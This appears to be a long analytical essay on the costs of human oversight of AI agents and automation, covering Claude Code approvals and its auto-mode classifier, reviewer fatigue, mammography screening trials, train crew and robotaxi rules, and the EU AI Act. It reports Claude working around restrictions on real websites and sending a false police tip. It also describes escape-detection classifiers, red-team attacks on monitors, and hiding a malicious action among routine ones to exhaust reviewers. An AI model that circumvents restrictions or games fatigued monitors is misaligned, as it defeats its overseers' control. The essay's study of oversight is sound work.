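| 3 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 105 | 169 | 101 | 2.7 |

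An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would almost never finish a 100-step job without an error, so a single check at the end is impractical. It is cheapest to split the job into five chains of 20 steps, which need about 14 checks in total. At 99 percent reliability, a single chain of 100 steps is best and needs about three checks. Better AI therefore reduces the number of checks fairly gradually in a long job of similar steps.

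The cost of human oversight can also cause an abrupt change in how a firm uses AI. Demirer and colleagues give an example with one difficult step and one easy step. As the AI improves, the firm first uses it only for the easy step, and costs fall slowly. Once the AI's quality passes a threshold, the firm gives it both steps and keeps a person only to check the end result. After that, small improvements in the AI save much more.

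The newer version, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), describes checking as a fixed cost of the chain, since reading the final report takes the same effort whether the AI did one step or three. It also tests the theory against data on tasks people give to Anthropic's AI. AI tends to do neighbouring steps, and a given step is more likely to go to AI in workflows where the steps around it do too. This fits the theory, but the data don't measure how much checking people save.

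In this model, the fixed cost eliminates the intermediate checks, but the last one always survives because the model assumes that every chain ends with a person. The model also assumes that a failure only wastes an attempt and that the final check always detects it. That is reasonable for a draft report, but if the AI deletes a customer database at step 12, a check at step 100 is too late to prevent the damage.

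### Checking early

A firm that can afford only a few checks should probably make the first ones early. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an agent that doesn't fully know what its user wants and drifts further from it the longer it works alone. If every check took the same time, the best schedule would space them almost evenly. But a reviewer who rereads the whole draft each time spends longer on later checks. Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between checks should then stay the same or grow as the work goes on. If rereading time rises steeply enough, all the checks should come at the start.

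The test used ten web pages, each built in ten stages with three checks. Scores are out of ten, and reading effort is the total number of stages the reviewer had to look through.

| Stages at which checks took place | Reading cost | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 24 | 6.58 |

Checks at stages 1, 3 and 6 required a third less reading than evenly spaced checks, and the difference in quality was within the margin of error. In a second test, agents wrote parts of 40 research papers, and the timing of the checks made little difference to quality. AI models acted as both reviewer and judge in these tests, so the results don't account for human fatigue or forgetfulness.

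Real failures also support checking agents' work early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The first error typically came 18 percent of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further two thirds of the run. A person who checked only at the end would have let the agents waste most of their work.

The principle of checking early applies best to misunderstandings about what the user wants. A dangerous command can come at any stage, so a firm that moves all its checks to the beginning needs another way to catch dangerous commands. Luo and Ding also suggest keeping a final review in practice. They take the number of checks as given, so they don't address whether the firm should pay for any.

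### Two agents with the same accuracy

The amount of review also depends on whether an agent can flag answers that might be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence percentage. Answers with confidence above a threshold went through automatically, and the rest went to a clinician.

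If c is the share of answers that go through without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the accuracy of the clinicians on the rest, the overall reliability is

c × a + (1 − c) × h

Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To meet a reliability target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 percent of its answers to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6 percent because its confidence better predicted its mistakes. The published figures imply that the answers Sonnet 5 did not send to a person were right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4.

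The difference between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet may partly reflect which confidence percentages each system happened to state. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether an answer was right. Yet Qwen needed review for 61.9 percent of its answers and MiniMax for only 33.9 percent. Qwen's stated percentages didn't allow a threshold close to the reliability target, so it ended up with more review and more reliability than it needed.

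The saving can also disappear when a hospital has to hire whole employees. With 10,000 questions a year and 20 minutes per review, reviews would take about 0.6 of a clinician's working year for Sonnet and about 0.8 for GPT-5.4, so a hospital hiring only for this job would need one person either way. With 100,000 questions, it would need seven people for Sonnet and nine for GPT-5.4.

To meet a stricter target of 85 percent reliability, every system had to send more than 90 percent of its answers to people. No arrangement could exceed 90 percent reliability, because Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that clinicians are right 90 percent of the time. If clinicians were right less than about 81 percent of the time, the GPT-5.4 arrangement would miss even the 76 percent target, while Sonnet's would still meet it if they were right 68 percent of the time.

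### How often people say yes

Programmers who use Claude Code have been choosing to give up approvals. A study Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). After 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent (Resilient Cyber, *The human in the loop illusion*).

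Some of these users kept supervising. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study, reports that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for beginners. The experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. Watching is still fairly easy when the typical turn lasts 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

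By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They had switched off the requests from the start in 25 percent of interactive sessions. But when the agent presented a plan, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. People have more reason to read a plan because a single decision about it affects everything that follows. However, the agent may not follow the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

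Most requests are harmless, so a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

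The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a product to promote, since it was replacing approvals with an automated check. People might be more careful with their own files, but the refusal rate of 13.6 percent would have to rise a lot before approvals offered much protection.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires when given too many requests. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. The simulation uses 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57 percent of the dangerous ones. Sending 64 percent of the actions let through 42 percent of the dangerous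 ones, because the reviewer was less tired when they arrived. Doubling the capacity to 50 lowered the smallest achievable share to 22 percent.

An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when most routine actions went to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40 percent of the time. When only about a quarter went to the reviewer, the attack didn't start to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

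Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue, not from observing people. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that people get worse, but its testers started at 17 percent, far below Turan's perfect reviewer. Sending people fewer requests would prevent some of the decline but wouldn't raise that low starting point.

### Finding errors after the fact

Auditing avoids most of these interruptions, but a firm that checks only a small sample can take a long time to find a problem. Suppose its agents finish 40 tasks a day and make a particular serious error in one task out of 200, or once every five working days. If the firm audits one task in ten, it will take 50 working days on average to find the first example, even if the auditor never misses one. By then the agents will have made the error about ten times. Auditing half the tasks would cut the average to ten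 days and two errors, but would take five times as much work.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's own tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Some of the websites were run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

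Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Because it found the problem late, it had to answer for a series of incidents and restrict tests that had caused no trouble. A person reviewing the tip before Claude sent it could have stopped it in seconds, but only if they read it carefully.

A firm can respond to trouble faster by having software watch for particular kinds of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, now used in some internal tests, that looks for attempts by a model to escape its test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company doesn't have to pay someone to watch every test, but the classifier works only for behaviour it can recognise.

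### Dropping reviewers and bringing people back

Most teams that stop approving commands still review the finished work. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents run overnight and engineers review the resulting code in the morning. The code can wait until then, so the company doesn't need a night shift to review it.

StrongDM, an American software company, went further. In early 2026, it described a three-person team whose rules bar people from writing or reviewing code. Agents write the programs, and the team judges them by how they perform in test scenarios that the agents can't see while they work. The company has published some of the resulting software, so the method can produce usable programs, but its own account is weak evidence of how many faults a human reviewer would have found. People still provide some oversight by deciding what the software should do and how to test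 it. The cost of that work is largely fixed, so it makes more sense for a team that produces a lot of code.

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, while the AI continued to handle much of the work.

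The new recruits worked remotely in an arrangement that Siemiatkowski compared to Uber's. If people can log in when there is demand, the company pays for fewer idle hours and can keep offering human service even when there isn't enough work to fill ordinary shifts. These workers mainly answer customers and don't supervise the AI, so Klarna's case is only indirect evidence about oversight. It does show that a firm can reverse a cut when customers notice the difference, though a firm whose errors stay hidden has less reason to do so.

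### AI systems that check other AI systems

Automated checking could let a small human team supervise many agents. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated checking the default for most Claude Code subscribers. A separate AI classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

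This check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and its performance didn't fall in long sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two older alternatives. Users could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated space that takes a lot of work to maintain, or turn off all approval requests and accept the risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

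If a classifier approved 99 percent of the 2,400 daily actions in the earlier example, a person could review the remaining 24 in 48 minutes. Most of those 24 would be suspicious, which should make it easier for the reviewer to stay attentive. The classifier's cost rises and falls with the number of actions, so a firm can use it at any scale.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, having people approve every action in addition to using the classifier would add very little protection. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those 116. Using both would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the ten reviewers in the earlier example would stop between three and four extra dangerous actions a year, at a cost of roughly $146,000 per action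 stopped. A firm would do better to drop those approvals unless each such action would do more than $146,000 in damage.

Those six refusals also suggest that people and the classifier share some blind spots. If their mistakes were unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Six is too few to measure the overlap precisely, but a firm shouldn't assume that two checks make independent mistakes. Two classifiers that each miss 11 percent of dangerous actions would together miss about 1 percent if their mistakes were independent, but still 11 percent if they made the same mistakes.

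AI models' errors may overlap even more, since the models learn from similar data and often come from the same company. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as monitors on cases in which a value plainly didn't belong in the field where it appeared. A 20-line program got every case right. The models averaged 61 percent, when guessing would give 50, and the more capable ones were not clearly better. A firm may therefore gain more from combining an AI monitor with simple fixed rules than from adding a second AI monitor.

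Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about AI judges. In 72 percent of the failed runs they studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate judge that read the evidence could have caught many of these errors, though the study shows only that the evidence was available. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, so the findings also depend on one AI's ability to recognise the mistakes of others.

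Outside testers can find some of the shared blind spots. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with artificial examples and gave Anthropic the ones that succeeded. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent, and it also did better on attacks Anthropic had never seen. This is a good use of a small human team because each weakness they find improves the checking of every later action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

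Even a small review team can become too expensive when the automated check flags few actions. For an agent that handles payments day and night, keeping someone on duty to review five flagged actions a day would cost $250,000 a year, or about $137 per action. If those actions can't wait until morning, the firm could have the software refuse them all. This removes the human reviewer but is much safer than approving them all, and it may be the cheapest choice when a refusal only causes inconvenience.

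## Breast-cancer screening: replacing some human readings

If fixed costs drive people out of oversight, human work should shrink more gradually in breast screening than in a truck or at a small review desk. A doctor can read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, days after it is taken, so nobody has to stay with the machine or cover a night shift. Each reading takes about a minute, and the doctor has plenty of other work.

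### Two readers for every scan

Most organised screening programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a case usually goes to a consensus meeting or an arbitrator if the two disagree or both see something suspicious. The second reader can catch a cancer that the first missed, and the discussion limits how many healthy women return for further tests.

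Double reading doubles the human work even though the vast majority of scans are negative, as Chae (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. In Britain, about 2.1 million women are screened each year and fewer than 1 percent of scans show signs of cancer, Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. Experienced breast radiologists are also scarce, which makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

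### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could decide which scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-western Sweden to ordinary double reading or to the AI-supported method.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2 percent of the total. The software also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists had instructions to read the image before turning on the marks. If the software failed to score a scan, two radiologists read it.

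| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, the reading workload fell by 44 percent, both in the interim results for the first 80,000 women and in the full trial. The interim results are in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), and the final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In the full trial, cancers between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically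 significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to test whether the AI method was much worse than double reading, and the results make that unlikely.

The improvement from 73.8 to 80.5 percent also needs careful interpretation, because radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Finding a cancer earlier can still help her, and most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

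A radiologist read every scan in the trial, so strictly speaking, humans still fully oversaw the AI. But the AI alone decided that about 92 percent of the women would have one reader instead of two, and nobody checked that decision case by case.

### Hours that can go to other work

The time saved in the trial was too small to eliminate one full-time job, assuming an average of one minute per scan. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of routine screening in Germany, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that AI had labelled normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The assumed average is higher because some scans take much longer.

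Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms in MASAI. Each would have spent about 138 hours a year on this if all the women had had double reading, and about 77 hours if all had had the AI-supported method. The AI-supported method would save each radiologist about 61 hours a year, or a week and a half of work. Together the 16 would save about 980 hours a year, roughly six tenths of a full-time job.

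A hospital can use the 61 hours saved because its radiologists also perform biopsies and examine women called back after screening. Their time can be split between tasks almost freely, as could that of the zoologist who spent less time identifying animals in photographs. A firm that employed one person only to read mammograms couldn't save six tenths of that person's salary.

The readings are also easy to separate, since dropping the second reading of one scan doesn't affect the reading of the next. MASAI's radiologists read in sessions and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. A hospital with fewer scans to read can hold fewer sessions.

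The hospital would bear most of the fixed cost of having readers even if AI read every mammogram, because it would still have to employ and train breast radiologists to diagnose the women with suspicious scans. The software isn't a large obstacle either. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls the hurdle "rather low" in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, since a clinic mainly has to connect the AI to its existing computer systems. So, unlike at the invoice firm, the benefit of human reading doesn't have to cover the cost of a whole desk.

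The AI also ranks the scans well enough that those read twice include most of the cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists detected in a set of Norwegian scans. If that share also held in Sweden, screening detected a cancer in about one in 13 of the scans with two readers and about one in 1,100 of the scans with one reader, so a second reading of a low-risk scan would rarely find anything.

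### When readers trust the score

The one person who reads a low-risk scan has a difficult job, because people tend to miss rare targets and no colleague will notice the mistake. The researchers in MASAI deliberately used this tendency by showing radiologists the risk score as they read, hoping to reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones.

For the riskiest 1 percent of scans, the radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the AI's finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9 percent of these women. This is good evidence that they used their own judgement about the AI's alarms. It doesn't show how well they would notice a cancer that the AI had scored as low-risk, which is where too much trust would be most dangerous. In the Norwegian data, only about 45 percent of the cancers found between screenings had received the top score.

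Performance did not seem to decline as the radiologists got used to the AI. Subtracting the interim results from the final ones shows that the detection rate in the AI group rose from 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women among earlier participants to about 7.2 among later ones, while the rate with double reading fell from 5.1 to 4.6. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to use the AI and trusting it more. But the later group is small, and a 20-month trial can't show how carefully radiologists will read after five or ten years, when some may also have lost skill.

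The AI also changes. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the detected cancers in the Norwegian scans, but it was no better at ranking the cancers found between screenings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's AI ran at 12 British sites, without affecting patients, its scores differed enough from those in earlier data that the threshold needed adjustment. Someone therefore has to keep measuring the AI's performance after a programme adopts it. This oversight is a fixed cost, so the cost per scan can be low in a region with tens of thousands of scans a year.

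### Adoption by public programmes

Many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, and so have programmes elsewhere in Europe. This adoption is recent, but it is better evidence than the trial alone that one reader plus AI can work as a routine arrangement.

England is still testing whether AI can replace some human readings. The EDITH trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will include nearly 700,000 women, according to Zhang. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, describes three groups. The first has ordinary double reading. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI sorts the scans first, then one person reads low-scoring scans and two read high-scoring ones. The researchers will also compare costs and record how long readers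 work and how large their batches are, which could help show whether readers' attention slips.

At least one person will read every scan in EDITH, and at least two will make the final decisions about cancer detection. A health service could choose this rule for safety even if a cheaper method were available. Germany's national programme requires two independent radiologists, so a clinic there can't copy the Swedish method unless the rules change. As with robotaxis, such rules make it hard to know what costs alone would lead to.

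Public health systems also have different incentives from a trucking company. A rival can't take a region's patients by screening more cheaply without radiologists. A health service that misses a cancer may later have to pay for more expensive treatment, so it bears more of the cost of its errors than a firm whose mistakes mostly hurt strangers. Both differences make it easier to keep human readers.

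The shortage of radiologists also matters, because a hospital with too few of them benefits from each hour it frees, whereas a firm with enough staff may gain nothing until it can cut a post. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists. AI reading is therefore unlikely to put many radiologists out of work soon, and I expect a system with a surplus would face a harder choice.

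### Scans that nobody reads

A programme that keeps one reader for every scan can't reduce its workload much further than MASAI did. If every scan in the AI group had had exactly one reader, with the same number of consensus meetings, the workload would have fallen by about 48 percent instead of 44. A larger reduction requires leaving some scans to the AI alone.

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, tested replacing some human readings with AI in a study of 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. The AI passed low-risk scans as normal by itself, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest, according to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer. About two thirds of the scans needed no radiologist, and the reading workload was 63.6 percent lower than with double reading, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Cancer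 detection rose by more than 15 percent, but recalls also rose by about 14 percent, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

Every scan in the Córdoba trial also had ordinary double reading, so no woman depended on the AI alone. This made the trial safe and allowed a direct comparison, but a clinic that left two thirds of its scans unread would have no such backup. The German study also only simulated skipping the 56.7 percent of scans that its AI had labelled normal. Radiologists already read those scans quickly, so based on the median times above, skipping them would save only about 40 percent of the reading time.

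Jessie Gommers, the lead author of MASAI's final results, thinks screening still needs at least one radiologist, according to Sky News' *AI-assisted mammograms result in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers, study suggests* (2026). The last human reading of a low-risk scan is worth its cost only if it finds enough cancers. Chae describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional breast scans in which letting AI choose the scans for radiologists would have cut human reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had detected.

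In a programme that screens 100,000 women and would find 500 cancers with double reading, the Norwegian proposal would miss 13 or 14 of those cancers. It would need about 60,000 readings, compared with about 115,000 under the Swedish method. At a minute each, the Swedish method's extra 55,000 readings would take about 920 hours, or nearly 70 hours for each cancer the Norwegian proposal would miss, even if the single reader found them all. Three-dimensional scans take longer to read, so the real figure would be higher.

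Spending seventy hours of a radiologist's time to find one cancer may well be worthwhile, but the health service might save more lives by leaving the low-risk scans to the AI if those hours could shorten the wait for biopsies or let the programme screen more women. Radiologists would still read the other scans, because the hospital can keep paying for a few hours of reading without employing a full-time reader.

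## Which policies could keep partial oversight affordable

The invoice firm has to pay for its whole review desk or close it, whereas a hospital can pay a radiologist for a few hours of reading scans because the radiologist has other work to do. A government that wants the desk to stay open has to order the firm to keep it or reduce what the firm gains by closing it.

Suppose a law makes the firm keep its desk but lets it decide how many invoices to check. The desk still has a fixed cost of $500,000 a year, and each uncaught error costs the firm $200 and other people another $200. The table compares keeping the desk with closing it.

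| Error rate | Firm's yearly loss from keeping the desk | Harm that other people avoid | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80% | $25,000 | $1,085,000 | $1,060,000 |
| 0.60% | $280,000 | $700,000 | $420,000 |
| 0.47% | $416,000 | $420,000 | About zero |
| 0.40% | $469,000 | $249,000 | −$220,000 |
| 0.30% | $500,000 | $0 | −$500,000 |

When the error rate is just below 0.82 percent, the firm would close the desk without the law, and keeping it open is well worth the cost. Below about 0.47 percent, the law costs more than it saves, and at 0.30 percent the firm pays for a desk that has nothing worth checking. A mandate therefore needs a way to end if the error rate falls that low. The table also assumes that reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in front of them. If they approve everything unread, the law helps nobody at any error rate.

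### Two people on every train

A full-scale example of a mandate is the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, an April 2024 regulation that requires at least two crew members on most American trains. Under the rule, a railway can't avoid paying the second person's wage by automating more. Crews had shrunk from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit judgment that decided whether the rule would stand.

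On a typical train, an engineer does nearly all the driving. The second crew member, a conductor, manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The conductor can also notice the engineer's mistakes, but doesn't supervise an AI system. Railways now have an automatic system, Positive Train Control, designed to prevent collisions and derailments caused by speeding, but the agency counted eight safety functions of a conductor that the system doesn't perform.

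The rule has several exceptions. Small and regional railways that had used one-person crews for at least two years may continue after notifying the agency. They may also start new one-person operations if they carry no hazardous materials. The largest railways need approval and must show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. The agency takes public comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving the application.

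Trains with one person aboard must have an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then brakes if the engineer stops responding. An earlier rule required alerters only on locomotives running above 25 miles an hour, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. The alerter is a cheap way to do part of the job of a second crew member.

The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, compared with up to $27.7 million for a version it proposed in 2016. Most of that would go toward applying for approval or keeping an exception. The estimate includes no extra wages because the largest railways already use at least two people on their main-line trains. The railways objected that it omits the largest cost, the savings they will lose if they can't reduce their crews later. The court's majority called those lost savings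 speculative, since a railway can still get approval for smaller crews, and noted that the 2016 estimate had included only about $2 million in net wages.

Counting those lost savings can greatly increase the rule's estimated cost. At the 7 percent discount rate behind the court's figures, $6.6 million over ten years is about $940,000 a year, enough to pay nine people a hypothetical $100,000 each. If the rule kept 1,000 conductors whom the railways would otherwise have done without, it would cost $100 million a year at the same pay. If the large railways would have kept two people anyway, the rule costs them almost nothing but also makes their trains no safer.

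The safety evidence is weak on both sides. In July 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. In 2019 the agency attributed the derailment to the crew member's failure to follow rules, not to the lack of a second person. To justify its 2024 rule, the agency cited a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents caused by human factors between 2013 and 2022. The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, pointed out that the agency hadn't connected those accidents with crew size. Most trains have at least two people aboard, so the rise is weak evidence against one-person crews.

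The agency also relied on testimony. One former engineer said the horn and bell had failed to warn a small child on the track, and credited the conductor with saving the child's life by running out onto the nose of the engine. Rescues like this are a real benefit, but nobody knows how often they happen, and the agency admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on the rule's benefits. The railways produced no evidence that crew size makes no difference.

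The court upheld the rule 2–1 on 11 August 2026. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote for the majority that the agency didn't have to wait for enough accidents to be statistically certain. The Trump administration had defended the Biden-era rule, and BLET, a union of train crews, praised it for doing so.

The approval process could still make the rule fail. The railways consider the "as safe or safer" standard virtually impossible to meet. If they are right, the largest railways will never run the one-person trains that could show whether one person is enough, and the mandate will stay in place indefinitely.

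### Limits on vehicles per supervisor

A rule can also allow pooling but limit it. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. Buses must have a driver or safety officer aboard, and trucks must have one "in principle". Safety officers must be able to take control in an emergency, and local authorities may set stricter requirements.

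A limit of three cars per worker would remove most of the savings from remote assistance. The next table compares two fixed ratios with the earlier estimate of how many workers a fleet needs if about one request in ten has to wait.

| Cars | Workers needed | Workers at one per 30 cars | Workers at one per 3 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 300 | 9 | 10 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 100 | 1,000 |

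At the hypothetical American wages, a limit of three cars per worker would bring the cost of supervision to about $83,000 per car each year, compared with $5,000 in a large fleet without the limit. In China, three of Pony.ai's cars in Shenzhen together brought in about 1,014 yuan a day in February 2026. Five employees can staff one position around the clock, and paying them 6,000 yuan a month each would have used nearly all of that revenue.

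More staff wouldn't necessarily improve supervision. If each car needs a minute of help an hour, a worker with three cars spends three minutes of each hour helping and the other 57 watching. Few people can stay alert on such a schedule.

The Chinese ratio has not bound every operator, since Pony.ai was aiming for 30 cars per assistant by the end of 2025. Read literally, the guidelines allow remote supervision only for "fully" autonomous taxis and require a supervisor aboard "highly" autonomous ones, the category that covers today's robotaxis. Companies run cars without one anyway, with permission from individual cities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group that published a translation, had found no final version of the guidelines by October 2025.

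Chinese rules are changing quickly. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) still described them as fragmented in April 2026. Shenzhen then revised its own law, effective 1 July 2026 (Trivium China, *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis*, 2026). A mandatory national safety standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Newsgd, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*).

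Germany regulates what a supervisor must do but does not fix the number of vehicles per supervisor. Its regulation on autonomous driving, as reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, assigns duties to the manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and a "technical supervision", a person who can remotely shut the vehicle down or approve a manoeuvre. According to the Bundestag's research service, Level 4 vehicles may drive only in areas that the authorities have individually approved. An operator can therefore assign each supervisor as many vehicles as the technology allows, but needs approval for each new area.

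Other German duties raise the cost of each vehicle. The keeper must fully inspect each one every 90 days, which would mean about 33 inspections a day for a fleet of 3,000. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls the fixed interval disproportionate because the vehicles diagnose themselves continuously. Bitkom represents the digital industry, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but self-diagnosis seems a good reason to tie inspections to risk.

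Germany has a separate regulation for remote driving. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and allows trials for five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The regulation can do little to make remote driving cheaper, since each moving vehicle still needs its own driver.

The table above also shows that no single ratio suits fleets of every size. One worker per 30 cars is too few for a fleet of 30, where half of all requests would have to wait, and more than necessary for a fleet of 3,000. A regulator could instead limit waiting times, for example by requiring operators to answer nine requests in ten immediately and to have a tested plan for a city-wide power cut. Operators could then reduce their staff as the software improved. But the regulator would need to know how often cars request help, and seven companies refused to give Senator Markey that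 information.

### Duties of meaningful review

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the quality of human supervision as well as its presence. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

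These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas like employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products like medical devices.

In the fixed-cost model, legal duties to provide human oversight raise the fixed cost F, through training and documentation, and the cost v of each check, since a careful check takes longer. Neither increase gives a firm a reason to supervise. The firm can't legally drop its reviewers in response, but it can save money by letting them work faster, and outsiders can't easily tell a fast reviewer from a careful one.

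*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer has to meet. The person must have the power to change what happens, know enough to recognise a risk and respond to it, be able to concentrate and act on their decisions, and want to reduce the risk. An overseer whose stop button doesn't work lacks the necessary power, and even a perfectly trained overseer can't stay focused on a fleet of vehicles so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander.

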